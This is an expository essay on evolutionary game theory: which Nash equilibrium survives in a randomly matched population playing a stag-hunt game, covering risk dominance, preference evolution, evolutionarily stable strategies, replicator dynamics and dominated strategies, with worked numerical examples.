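# Which Nash equilibrium survives when a population plays in random pairs

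## The problem of several equilibria in a population that meets in pairs

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviors spread or die out in a population when the success of each depends on what everyone else is doing. Biologists developed it to explain, for example, animal fights and sex ratios. Economists took it up in earnest around 1990, largely because their main tool for predicting how people will act in a game is Nash equilibrium, and many games have more than one. If a population settles down as it adjusts over time, a model of the adjustment might show which equilibrium to expect.

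A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has at least one if players may use mixed strategies, choosing among their actions with fixed probabilities. The same paper contains some small games with three equilibria each. Nash called these "unsolvable" because two players who follow different equilibria may play a combination that is not an equilibrium. Nash remarked beside one of them that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" a particular equilibrium, but did not describe the tests or explain the tendency.

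### The example game

*Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) uses a two-action game with the same difficulty. Two players each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice, and each earns the amount in the table. We will call this the example game.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **You play A** | 8 | 0 |
| **You play B** | 4 | 6 |

If both players choose A, each earns 8, and a player who switched to B alone would earn 4. If both choose B, each earns 6, and a player who switched to A alone would earn 0. Both combinations are therefore Nash equilibria, and both are strict, which means that a player who switches alone always earns less. One player choosing A and the other B is not an equilibrium, because the player on A earns 0 and would earn 6 by switching to B.

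There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the partner plays A with probability *p*, then A earns 8*p* on average and B earns 4*p* + 6(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* = 0.6. When both players choose A with this probability, each expects 4.8, which is less than in either strict equilibrium. Neither player gains or loses by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium but not a strict one.

Games of this shape are called stag hunts, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A is the joint venture, which gives the highest payoff if the partner joins in, and B is the cautious choice. Such games are common in economic life. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, describes a team whose output depends on its least diligent member, so that each member does best to work hard if everyone else does and to slack if anyone else slacks.

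Game theorists have proposed many refinements of Nash equilibrium, stricter definitions that rule out equilibria resting on empty threats or on choices that a small mistake would upset. These don't help here because both equilibria are strict, and van Damme and Carlsson (1993) point out in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* that strict equilibria survive all the established refinements. In the table, A is the better choice when the chance of meeting A is above 0.6 and B is better when it is below, so small doubts won't make a player who expects A or a player who expects B switch.

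Nash's own case for equilibrium was roughly that a rational prediction should be unique, that the players should be able to work it out, and that knowing it should give none of them a reason to depart from it. According to van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, this argument makes sense only if the theory picks out a single equilibrium in each game, which it does not do.

If players could talk beforehand, they would probably agree on A in the example game. Mailath reports an objection by the game theorist Robert Aumann that applies to some other stag hunts, where a player who means to take the cautious action still earns more if the partner takes the risky one. A player in such a game will promise the risky action whatever they plan to do, so the promise carries no information. In the example game, someone who secretly means to play B earns 6 against B and only 4 against A, and so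 has no motive to lure the partner into A. But strangers who meet once in a large population may have no chance to talk, and assuming that they will act as though they had talked is a further step. Van Damme and Carlsson think this step comes close to "simply postulating collective rationality". They also doubt that the better equilibrium is always the intuitive one. Their example is a bet that pays you 10,000 dollars if a stranger accepts the same bet and costs you 90,000 if the stranger declines. They suspect that many people would hesitate to accept it even after discussing it.

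### The better equilibrium and the safer one

In their 1988 book on equilibrium selection, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two criteria that conflict in the example game. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium. All A is payoff-dominant because it gives each player 8, while all B gives each player 6. Risk dominance concerns a player who doesn't know what the partner will do. In a symmetric two-action game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner equally likely to play either action. Against such a partner, A gives an average payoff of 4 and B gives 5, so all B is risk-dominant.

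The general condition is worth having. Write *a* for the payoff to A against A, *b* for A against B, *c* for B against A and *d* for B against B. Then A does better against the fifty-fifty partner when *a* + *b* > *c* + *d*, or, rearranged,

*a* − *c* > *d* − *b*.

The left side is what a player loses by switching alone when everyone plays A, and the right side is what a player loses by switching alone when everyone plays B. In the example game these losses are 4 and 6, so the inequality fails and the better equilibrium is the riskier one. They also give the 0.6 in the mixed equilibrium, as 6 / (4 + 6). A is worth playing only if a player is more than 60 per cent sure that the partner will play A. B risk-dominates A exactly when this threshold is above one half.

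When a two-action game is not symmetric, the two players' losses may differ. Harsanyi and Selten's rule multiplies them and picks the equilibrium with the larger product (16 against 36 in the example game). *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a Nobel seminar, applies the rule to the game in which Nash had noted that tests tended to favour one equilibrium. The product is 30 at that equilibrium and 6 at the other. Nash's single, unexplained report is weak evidence, but it supports risk dominance.

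Harsanyi and Selten nonetheless ranked payoff dominance first when the two conflict. Van Damme and Carlsson note that Harsanyi and Selten knew how questionable its justification was, and Harsanyi reversed the ranking in 1995. Payoff dominance can be expected to predict poorly when players merely adjust to one another, as a change to the payoffs shows. Adding 3 to both payoffs in the column where the partner plays B makes the A row 8 and 3 and the B row 4 and 9, so all B becomes the better equilibrium for everyone. But A is still better by 4 against a partner who plays A, and B is still better by 6 against a partner who plays B. Any process driven only by those differences leads to the same outcome in both games, although the payoff-dominant equilibrium has changed from all A to all B.

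### From reasoning players to populations

Nash's doctoral dissertation contains a second interpretation of equilibrium, which he called "mass action" and which textbooks left out for decades. Jörgen Weibull explained it at the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues recorded. Nash imagined a large population for each position in the game, with one participant drawn at random from each population every time the game is played. The participants need not know the game's structure or be able to do complicated reasoning. They only gather experience of how well the available actions do. If that experience is good enough, they will use only actions that do best against the current mix of actions, and a mix in which everyone does so is by definition a Nash equilibrium.

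In a symmetric game, one population can fill both positions. Members then don't have to randomize to produce the example game's mixed equilibrium, because six in ten can always play A while the other four always play B, with both groups earning 4.8 on average. All A and all B are also equilibria. Under the mass-action interpretation, an equilibrium is therefore a set of proportions rather than a set of mutually consistent thoughts, but there are still three of them.

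In a remark from his dissertation that Blume (1995) quotes in *Population Games*, Nash said that one can expect only "some sort of approximate equilibrium", since the information and the frequencies will be imperfect. A more serious problem is that a population can be at rest without being at a Nash equilibrium. Weibull showed that if members only copy one another, a population in which everyone does the same thing stays where it is even when an unused action would give a higher payoff, because there is nobody to copy that action from. An argument that a population at rest is at a Nash equilibrium therefore needs to include a source of new behaviour.

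Biologists arrived at the population view separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) begins the history with R. A. Fisher, who in 1930 explained why many species have about as many males as females, even where most males never mate. How well a trait does depends on how common it is, so a male can expect more descendants than a female when males are scarce, and fewer when females are scarce.

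Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, applied the same idea to animal fights. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and the accepted explanation was that restraint is good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price asked whether it could be good for the individual. They programmed five fighting strategies, simulated 2,000 contests for each possible pairing, and counted the payoffs as contributions to reproductive success: 60 for winning, −100 for serious injury, and smaller amounts for scratches and for time saved. In a population almost entirely of Hawks, who always fight dangerously, a Hawk averaged −19.5 per contest, while a Mouse, who retreats at the first sign of danger, averaged 19.5. Mice would therefore leave more offspring and become more common. The animals inherit their strategies, whereas players in the older theory chose theirs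 by deliberation. Differences in reproduction take the place of the player's search for a best reply.

### Type, fitness, random matching and mutation

The type of a member of the population is whatever it inherits or copies. It may be a fixed action such as "always play A", a rule for responding to what a partner did earlier, or a set of preferences that determines the action.

Fitness is the payoff that determines how fast a type spreads. For animals, it is roughly the expected number of surviving offspring. In an economic model, it might be the profit that keeps a firm in business, or the visible success that leads others to imitate. Players may want something other than fitness. A trader may care about fairness or revenge and act accordingly, but only the resulting payoffs determine whether such traders become more common.

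Random matching means that each player is equally likely to be paired with any other member of the population. This is a strong assumption, because in most real populations neighbours and relatives meet more often than they would by chance, and players who can recognise one another's type may seek out some partners and avoid others.

A mutation is a random change of strategy. The idea is familiar in biology, but its meaning is less obvious in a human population. Bergin and Lipman list several readings, including deliberate experiments, errors of calculation and pure noise, and argue that the choice among them matters. When everyone plays A, everyone already earns 8, the highest payoff in the game, so players have little reason to experiment. They have more reason when everyone plays B, because a higher payoff is possible. If mutations are pure noise, they should be equally common in both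 states. Blume contrasts mutations with the small mistakes used in older refinements. Those mistakes were only possibilities for players to reason about, whereas mutations in a population model actually happen and can move the population from one equilibrium to another.

### What "repeated" can mean

Writers on this subject use the word "repeated" for several different things, and a good many confused claims come from sliding between them.

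The same pair may play many rounds together. In an early experiment by Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, which Kuhn and colleagues mention, two people played a prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row. In that game each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With a lasting partner, a strategy can be a rule such as "play A until the other plays B", and a player's choice in one round can affect what the partner does in later rounds.

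Each player may instead play many rounds, each with a new partner. How that partner treated others then matters only if the player learns of it.

The population process runs for many periods, whatever happens within each one. In each period, members play, the shares of fitter types grow, and the next period starts from the new shares. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, study such a process with mutations that can arrive in every period instead of once at the start.

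A single model may involve more than one kind of repetition. In Maynard Smith and Price's model, animals exchange many moves within a contest, remember nothing from one contest to the next, and belong to a population that changes over generations. The claim that "repetition favours A" therefore means little unless we know what is being repeated.

### Before anyone says that evolution selects an equilibrium

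Evolutionary game theory did not solve the selection problem as easily as some had hoped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rival definitions of evolutionary stability multiplied, each with some intuitive appeal, but they fitted explicit models of change only imperfectly. A statement like "evolution selects all B" is shorthand for a chain of claims about a particular model, and whoever makes it should be able to answer the following questions, roughly in this order.

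1. What does each type earn on average, given the shares of all the types and the chances of meeting each?
2. When a rare newcomer appears among a common type, does the newcomer do worse? (A strategy that, once common, does better than any rare alternative is evolutionarily stable.)
3. Do pairs stay together long enough for one player's behaviour to influence the other's?
4. If partners change every round, what can a player know about the next one?
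5. Do members inherit actions, or preferences that lead to actions?
6. Do mutations keep arriving, and how many does it take to tip the population from all A to all B, or back again? (An equilibrium that keeps a positive share of the time as mutations become vanishingly rare is stochastically stable.)
7. Does the answer hold up under a different way of forming pairs, learning or making mistakes?
8. Do people in experiments end up where the model puts them, and soon enough for it to matter?

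## Working out each type's average fitness

To calculate each type's average fitness, we list the types and their shares of the population, decide what each possible pair of types plays, and enter in a table the fitness each type gets from each pairing. We then average along each row, weighting every entry by the chance of meeting that partner. Deciding what each pair plays is the hardest part of the calculation when types are preferences, but it takes no thought when types are fixed actions, since an "always A" type plays A against everyone.

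### Fixed actions

Suppose that a share *x* of a large population always plays A and everyone else always plays B. The fitness table is then simply the payoff table of the example game. Under random matching, any player meets an A player with probability *x*, so the averages are

A: 8*x* + 0(1 − *x*) = 8*x*

B: 4*x* + 6(1 − *x*) = 6 − 2*x*.

The two averages are equal at the mixed equilibrium, *x* = 0.6.

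The same sum works for any number of types. Write *s*(*j*) for the share of type *j* and *w*(*i*, *j*) for the fitness that type *i* gets when paired with type *j*. The average fitness of type *i* is

*F*(*i*) = Σ *s*(*j*) *w*(*i*, *j*),

where the sum runs over all types *j*, including *i* itself. The entries *w* can come from any kind of interaction. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), for example, they come from the way two types of farmer trade. For games played in larger groups, Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, replace the shares with binomial probabilities, one for each possible number of newcomers among a player's partners.

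Weighting the averages *F*(*i*) by the shares again gives the mean fitness of the whole population, which is 10*x*² − 8*x* + 6 in the example game. The mean does not reliably show which type has the higher average fitness. At *x* = 0.5, a few more A players would raise the mean, even though A players average 4 and B players average 5.

In a small population it matters that players do not meet themselves. Kandori, Mailath and Rob allow for this in their model. If *z* of the *N* members play A, an A player has only *z* − 1 possible partners who play A, and the averages become

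A: 8(*z* − 1) / (*N* − 1)

B: [4*z* + 6(*N* − *z* − 1)] / (*N* − 1).

A is now ahead only when *z* exceeds 0.6*N* + 0.2. The correction is a fifth of a player, which is negligible in a population of thousands. But in a population of ten with six on A, A players average 4.44 and B players 4.67, where the large-population formula gives a tie. A B player would earn 5.33 by switching to A, because six of the nine possible partners play A. So in a small population, unlike a large one, the type that earns more may not be the best reply. Here, a B player who copies the more successful type stays with B, while one who works out the best reply switches to A.

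### Expected and realised payoffs

These formulas give expected payoffs, averaged over all the partners a player might have met. A realised payoff is what a player actually earned from the partner it got. Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, writes out both for the same population. If a round of pairing happens to produce *k* mixed pairs, with A on one side and B on the other, the realised averages in the example game are

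A: 8(*z* − *k*) / *z*

B: [4*k* + 6(*N* − *z* − *k*)] / (*N* − *z*).

The number *k* varies from round to round even when nobody changes strategy. For example, if two of ten players use A, they meet each other with probability 1/9, and then A averages 8 and B averages 6. Otherwise both meet B players, and the averages are 0 for A and 5.5 for B. The expected payoffs are 0.89 for A and 5.56 for B, even though A earns more than B in one round out of nine on average.

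Most models use expected payoffs, usually on the assumption that everyone plays everyone else once per period or that players are matched infinitely often. In *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*, Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009) find neither justification compelling as stated. They prefer the weaker assumption that there are many rounds of pairing between changes of strategy, so the law of large numbers keeps realised average payoffs close to expected ones.

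Even when realised payoffs are close to expected payoffs, the two can lead to different outcomes if players respond abruptly to small differences. In a population of eight with five playing A, both types have an expected payoff of 32/7. If everyone then switches to whichever type did better, the modeller's tie-breaking rule decides the outcome under expected payoffs, while under realised payoffs the outcome approaches a coin toss as the number of rounds grows. Ellison and colleagues construct a three-player example with the same feature, and show that the discrepancy disappears if small differences in payoff change behaviour only slightly. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) found in *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching* that the choice between expected and realised payoffs can change which equilibrium a model selects.

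### Types that are preferences

If members inherit preferences, each pair plays an equilibrium of the game defined by the two players' preferences. The modeller therefore needs two sets of payoffs, one for what the players want and one for fitness.

Suppose two types play the example game. Ordinary types want fitness, so their preferences match the game's fitness values. Committed types always prefer A, whatever their partner does. Let *e* be the share of committed types, and suppose first that partners can see each other's type. Two committed players both play A. An ordinary player who sees a committed partner expects A and does best to play A too, which gives a fitness of 8 instead of 4. Two ordinary players have more than one equilibrium available, and we assume they play B. The table below shows the resulting fitness values.

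| | Partner committed | Partner ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed** | 8 | 8 |
| **Ordinary** | 8 | 6 |

Committed types average 8, and ordinary types average 8*e* + 6(1 − *e*) = 6 + 2*e*, which is only slightly more than 6 when committed types are rare. Committed types do better only because an ordinary player who recognises them gives up B.

When types are hidden, an ordinary player must choose the same action against committed and ordinary partners. If ordinary types play B, a committed player earns 8 against its own kind and 0 against everyone else, for an average of 8*e*. Ordinary players earn 4 against committed partners and 6 against each other, for an average of 6 − 2*e*. At *e* = 0.1, committed types earn 0.8 and ordinary types earn 5.8. This reverses the ranking with visible types, and the reversal holds for every *e* below 0.6.

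Once more than 60 per cent of partners play A, ordinary players, who want fitness, do better by playing A too. They switch, and both types earn 8, so the same two formulas can't be used to conclude that committed types do better above that threshold.

So far ordinary players have chosen B whenever B was an equilibrium, but other equilibria were also possible. The table lists all the equilibria in which ordinary players behave alike, for committed shares below 0.6.

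| Types | What ordinary players do | Committed earn | Ordinary earn | At *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | play B with each other | 8 | 6 + 2*e* | 8 and 6.2 |
| Visible | mix with each other, 60% A | 8 | 4.8 + 3.2*e* | 8 and 5.12 |
| Visible | play A with each other | 8 | 8 | 8 and 8 |
| Hidden | play B | 8*e* | 6 − 2*e* | 0.8 and 5.8 |
| Hidden | mix so that 60% of all play is A | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 and 4.8 |
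| Hidden | play A | 8 | 8 | 8 and 8 |

The committed type plays A in every row, but its average fitness at a share of one tenth is 0.8, 4.8 or 8, depending on the row. Fitness therefore depends on the mix of types, what players know about their partners, and which equilibrium each pair plays, as well as on the type itself.

### When there is no fitness function

Fixing the mix and the information still leaves three rows of the table for visible types and three for hidden ones. This is a gap in the model because an equation for a type's growth needs one fitness for each state of the population. Norman (2004) points out in *Dynamically Stable Preferences* that multiple equilibria rule out any well-defined function from preferences to fitness. The approach is also a little circular, since we turned to evolution because the game had several equilibria, but we can't compute the fitnesses that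 evolution acts on until we have chosen among them. Theorists have dealt with this in different ways.

Norman's own solution lets players observe each other's types almost exactly. Each player has a positive or negative bias, which is added to their payoff from A. Before playing, each player sees both players' biases with a small private error. This makes it a global game, a game in which players receive slightly different signals about the payoffs. Under suitable conditions, such a game has only one outcome.

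In the example game, a player with a bias above 6 plays A whatever the partner does, and a player with a bias below −4 always plays B. A player whose signal puts both biases at exactly 6 would be indifferent only if the partner were certain to play B. But the partner's signal may be slightly above 6, in which case the partner is certain to play A, so A is the better choice. A is therefore also better at signals slightly below 6, and the reasoning repeats at successively lower signals. The same reasoning extends the region where B is better upward from −4. As the errors shrink, the two regions meet where the biases add up to 2.

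This is also the threshold at which the risk-dominant equilibrium of the game *as the players see it* changes from all B to all A. Two ordinary players, each with a bias of 0, fall short of it and play B. When a player with a bias of 3 meets an ordinary player, the pair is past the threshold, so both play A and earn 8. A moderate bias toward A therefore works as well as full commitment. Because every pair now has only one outcome, average fitness is a well-defined function again.

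The drawback is that the modeller assumes risk dominance from the start. Someone who thinks that two ordinary players would agree on A will not accept the 6 in the first fitness table, and will find the global game persuasive only if they believe in the small errors and the long chain of reasoning. Norman (2012), in *Equilibrium selection and the dynamic evolution of preferences*, assumes only that some mechanism assigns one outcome to each combination of preferences. That is enough to define the dynamics, but part of the earlier theory of stable preferences is then indeterminate until someone specifies the mechanism.

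In Sandholm's (1998) *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change*, the equilibrium a population plays depends on its history. Players have biases of the same kind but cannot see anyone else's, and learn only the overall share *x* that plays A. A player prefers A if their bias is at least 6 − 10*x*, so the population is in equilibrium when the share of players with such a bias is exactly *x*. There may be many such shares. Sandholm assumes that people learn much faster than the mix of preferences changes, so behaviour is always at an equilibrium. As preferences shift, behaviour follows that equilibrium for as long as it exists and remains stable.

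The equilibrium's stability depends on how many players are nearly indifferent. If the share on A rises by a small amount *δ*, A becomes more attractive by 10*δ*, and players whose biases fell short of the threshold by less than that switch to A. If these players make up more than *δ* of the population, the share on A keeps rising. The equilibrium is therefore stable when the density of biases at the threshold is below one tenth of the population per unit of bias. Selection can push the density up to this limit, and then a large group switches at once. Sandholm compares these jumps with Timur Kuran's account of the revolutions in Iran in 1978–79 and Eastern Europe in 1989, where small changes in private preferences led to sudden changes in public behaviour.

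When committed types are hidden and make up a tenth of the population, the same principle selects the row that matches what ordinary players were already doing. If ordinary players were playing B, they keep playing B and committed types earn 0.8. This rule seems reasonable for a population with a history, but it makes the surviving equilibrium depend on where the population starts. In Sandholm's model, everyone ends up playing B if fewer than 60 per cent start on A, and A if more do. *Two-Speed Evolution of Strategies and Preferences In Symmetric Games* (Possajennikov, 2004) extends the two-speed approach to players who do know their partner's preferences.

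*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) describes the state of the population by the distribution of types together with the equilibrium being played, rather than trying to recover a fitness function. Each row of the table above is then a separate state with its own definite fitnesses, and one can ask whether newcomers would upset it. This approach is the most transparent of the three, and it works for both visible and hidden types. But it gives no reason to expect one row over another, and it needs a further assumption about what people play after newcomers arrive.

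Alger and Weibull instead keep the whole set of possible fitness pairs. They call a common type stable against a newcomer only if it earns strictly more in every equilibrium, and unstable if, however rare the newcomer is, the newcomer earns more in at least one. With visible types, ordinary players are unstable because committed newcomers do better in the first two rows. With hidden types, committed newcomers do worse in one row and tie in two, so ordinary players are neither stable nor unstable against them. The definition avoids an arbitrary choice, but it often leaves a type classified as neither.

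### How mistakes show up

A mistake here usually shows up when two people analyse the same game with the same types and reach opposite conclusions, even though both did the arithmetic correctly. They probably filled in the table from different equilibria. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2003) had this problem in *What to Maximize if You Must* when they let players observe preferences imperfectly. Different selections among the equilibria could give contradictory answers about whether a bias helps its owner, so they used an example with only one equilibrium.

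The definition of equilibrium can affect which preferences survive as much as the choice among equilibria does. Models with hidden preferences usually assume that players have correct beliefs about how the population behaves. Gamba (2011) requires only that beliefs fit what players have observed, and finds that unselfish preferences may then succeed even when hidden. If changing this assumption changes which preferences survive, the result depends heavily on the rule that turns preferences into actions.

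Other mistakes are visible in the table. If types are hidden, the table shouldn't show ordinary players playing A against committed partners and B against ordinary ones, because they can't tell the two apart. An entry that is neither one of the game's payoffs nor an average of them usually means that someone has counted satisfaction as fitness. A committed player with a bias of 7 may feel 7 better off for playing A against a B player, but its fitness from that meeting is 0.

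## Testing whether the fittest type takes over

The average fitnesses at a given set of shares show which type is growing now, but not whether it will replace the others, because the averages change as the shares do. A quick test is to check whether a rare newcomer can spread in a population of one type. A longer one is to follow the shares from one generation to the next.

### Can a rare newcomer get in?

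Suppose almost everyone uses strategy X and a small share *ε* uses Y. Against a partner who uses X, the lead of X over Y is *G* = *w*(X, X) − *w*(Y, X). Against a partner who uses Y, the lead is *H* = *w*(X, Y) − *w*(Y, Y). Under random matching, X is therefore ahead in average fitness by

(1 − *ε*)*G* + *εH*.

When *ε* is small, *G* decides the sign unless it is zero, in which case *H* does. X is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if two conditions hold for every other strategy Y:

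1. *w*(X, X) ≥ *w*(Y, X).
2. If these two are equal, *w*(X, Y) > *w*(Y, Y).

The first condition is that X is a Nash equilibrium strategy, and a strict equilibrium always passes the test. The second condition deals with ties. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two players earn 2 each if both choose the first of two strategies and 1 each otherwise. A population playing the second strategy is at a Nash equilibrium, since a lone newcomer playing the first also earns 1. But when two such newcomers meet, they earn 2 each, so their type spreads. Ties like this are common when strategies are rules for repeated play, and such games often have no ESS as a result.

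A mixed strategy can also pass. Suppose two animals compete for a resource worth 4, and an injured animal loses 8. A Hawk earns −2 on average against another Hawk and 4 against a Dove, while a Dove earns 0 against a Hawk and 2 against another Dove. Against an animal that plays each half the time, every strategy earns 1, so the first condition gives only ties. But the mixture does better against each newcomer than the newcomer does against its own kind. It earns −1 against a Hawk, where a Hawk would earn −2, and 3 against a Dove, where a Dove would earn 2.

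In the example game, A passes because it earns 8 against A, while B earns only 4. B passes because it earns 6 against B, while A earns 0. The mixed equilibrium, with A played 60 per cent of the time, fails. Every strategy earns 4.8 against the mix, but the mix earns only 6.4 against A, while A earns 8. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, finds that both pure strategies also pass in a stag hunt with different payoffs. The test therefore rules out the mixed equilibrium but doesn't decide between all A and all B.

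The test also doesn't measure how large an invasion each equilibrium can withstand. When A is the common strategy, the expression above equals 4 − 10*ε*, so A earns a higher payoff than B until B newcomers reach 40 per cent of the population. When B is common, the expression equals 6 − 10*ε*, and the threshold for A newcomers is 60 per cent.

### Following the shares

The simplest rule for growth multiplies each type's share by its fitness relative to the population mean. If A players earn 10 per cent more than the mean, their share is 10 per cent larger in the next generation. When the changes in each generation are small, a differential equation approximates this rule. Its standard form, the replicator equation, makes the growth rate of each type equal to its fitness minus the mean. For the share *x* that plays A in the example game, this gives

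d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(8*x* − (6 − 2*x*)) = *x*(1 − *x*)(10*x* − 6).

The share of A players rises if *x* is above 0.6 and falls if it is below, so the basin of attraction is the states above 0.6 for all A and the states below 0.6 for all B. At *x* = 0.59, A players earn 4.72 and B players earn 4.82. That difference of 0.1 is enough to move the population to all B, where everyone earns 6, although everyone would earn 8 at all A. The table applies the generation-by-generation rule to populations that start just below and just above the threshold, with fitness equal to the game's payoffs.

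| Generation | Start at 59%: share on A | Mean fitness | Start at 61%: share on A | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 4.76 | 61.0% | 4.84 |
| 4 | 54.7% | 4.62 | 64.8% | 5.02 |
| 8 | 29.7% | 4.51 | 78.9% | 5.91 |
| 12 | 0.0% | 6.00 | 96.2% | 7.56 |

Mean fitness in the first population falls to 4.40 in generation 7, as pairs of B players, who earn 6 each, replace pairs of A players, who earn 8 each. It then rises to 6 as mismatched pairs disappear. B keeps spreading during the decline because B players have higher average fitness than A players throughout.

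Friedman (1991), in *Evolutionary Games in Economics*, recommends finding the basins to identify the relevant equilibrium. In a symmetric coordination game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium always has the larger basin, because the other action takes over only if its starting share exceeds a threshold that is above one half. But a larger basin makes all B the more likely outcome only if the starting share is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For a population with a known history, the starting share determines which equilibrium it reaches.

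The same equation can describe people who imitate each other. Sandholm's survey *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007) gives a rule under which a player occasionally looks at a randomly chosen member of the population and, if that member earns more, copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. A players and B players meet with a frequency proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), and the one earning less switches at a rate proportional to the payoff gap, which gives the equation above.

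### When the fittest type does take over

For any two types *i* and *j*, the replicator equation implies that

d/d*t* ln(*s*(*i*)/*s*(*j*)) = *F*(*i*) − *F*(*j*).

The fitter type makes up a growing share of the population for as long as its fitness stays higher than the other type's. It takes over completely only if several assumptions hold.

Offspring must inherit their parent's type. If a tenth of every type's offspring were some other type, no type could disappear, however badly it did.

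Growth must also follow average fitness, which it doesn't under some reasonable imitation rules. Suppose a player looks at three others, considers the strategy that most of them use, and adopts it with a probability proportional to its payoff. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) studies rules of this kind, which give common strategies an advantage beyond their payoff. In the example game, this rule lowers the threshold for A from 0.6 to about 0.55. A population that starts with an A share of 0.59 therefore ends up all A, even though B players earn more at the start.

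For the fittest type to take over, the population must be large enough for chance to average out, and the fitness ranking must not reverse as the shares change. In the Hawk-Dove game, a rare Hawk earns almost 4 while Doves earn almost 2, so Hawks spread. Their advantage shrinks as they meet each other more often, and it disappears when they make up half the population. In the example game, the ranking reverses at a share of 0.6, but selection always moves the shares away from that point, so the fitter type stays fitter.

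The one-shot prisoner's dilemma meets all these conditions. In Sandholm's version, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If a share *x* cooperates, cooperators average 2*x* and defectors average 1 + 2*x*. Defectors always average exactly 1 more, so the ratio of defectors to cooperators grows exponentially. Starting from 1 per cent, defectors reach half the population after 4.6 units of time and 99 per cent after 9.2. The population's mean fitness is 1 + *x*, which falls over the same period from 1.99 to 1.01. A type can therefore take over by being fitter than its rivals at each moment, even if everyone ends up worse off.

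### Rest points and Nash equilibria

If a population settles down under the replicator equation, does it settle at a Nash equilibrium? Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, set out four results that game theorists call the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory:

- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, a state in which the shares do not change.
- Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable: the population stays near it after a small disturbance and eventually returns to it.
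- If a population that starts with every type present converges to a rest point, that point is a Nash equilibrium.
- Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

The third result holds because a type that would do better than the mean at the rest point would also do better than the mean near it. Its share would grow as the population approached that point, so the population could not converge to a point where the type is absent.

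The converse of each of the four results is false. Universal cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a rest point, since there are no defectors to reproduce, but it is not a Nash equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium of the example game is both a Nash equilibrium and a rest point, but the smallest disturbance sends the population away from it.

Friedman shows that much of this still holds under other growth rules, as long as fitter strategies gain on less fit ones. Nash equilibria are still rest points, and stable rest points are still Nash equilibria. Under the replicator equation, every ESS is asymptotically stable, though some stable states are not ESSs. Across Friedman's wider class, being an ESS is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability. With only two types, the choice of rule doesn't affect which states are stable, because a type's share can only go up or down and every such rule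 moves it in the same direction. The example game therefore has the same two basins under all of them.

The folk theorem's third result applies only to populations that converge, and some never do. Friedman describes a market in which buyers either inspect the goods or don't, and sellers are either honest or cheat. Buyers do better by inspecting when fewer than half of sellers are honest, and sellers do better by being honest when more than half of buyers inspect. When cheating is common, more buyers inspect, so more sellers become honest. Buyers then stop inspecting, and cheating returns. Under the replicator equation, the shares of inspecting buyers and honest sellers circle forever around the only Nash equilibrium, where both are one half. Other rules that favour the fitter strategy may move the shares closer to the equilibrium or further away.

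A single population can cycle if it has at least three types. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score *v*, a loss −*l* and a tie 0. The only Nash equilibrium plays each strategy a third of the time. Every strategy scores (*v* − *l*)/3 against this mixture, so whether it is an ESS depends on the second condition. The mixture scores (*v* − *l*)/3 against Rock, and Rock scores 0 against itself, so the mixture passes if *v* > *l*. The population then spirals in toward equal shares. If *v* = *l*, the shares go round in closed loops. Equal shares are still a Nash equilibrium if *v* < *l*, but the population spirals away from them and passes ever closer to all rock, all paper and all scissors in turn.

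No change to the equation removes this problem entirely. *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2011) cites earlier proofs that no reasonable dynamic reaches Nash equilibrium in every game.

### Strategies that should have died out

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy does better whatever the partner does. Defection, for example, strictly dominates cooperation. The equation for the ratio of two types shows why the replicator equation always eliminates a strategy that another pure strategy dominates. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that a large class of other sensible processes do not always eliminate such strategies.

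These processes meet four conditions: growth changes continuously with payoffs and population shares, better strategies tend to grow faster, the population stays unchanged only at Nash equilibria, and an unused strategy starts to spread when it is the best reply. The replicator equation fails the last two because it can't bring back a strategy that no one uses.

Rock-paper-scissors with an exact copy of Scissors added shows how a dominated strategy can survive. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −2. Players try strategies at random from the full list and switch with a probability proportional to how much they would gain. The population keeps cycling, and players who leave a losing strategy are equally likely to adopt Scissors or its twin. If the twin then scores a small amount *d* less in every match, Scissors strictly dominates it. Some players move from the twin to Scissors, but slowly, because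 they gain only *d*, while each turn of the cycle brings new players to the twin from strategies that are doing much worse.

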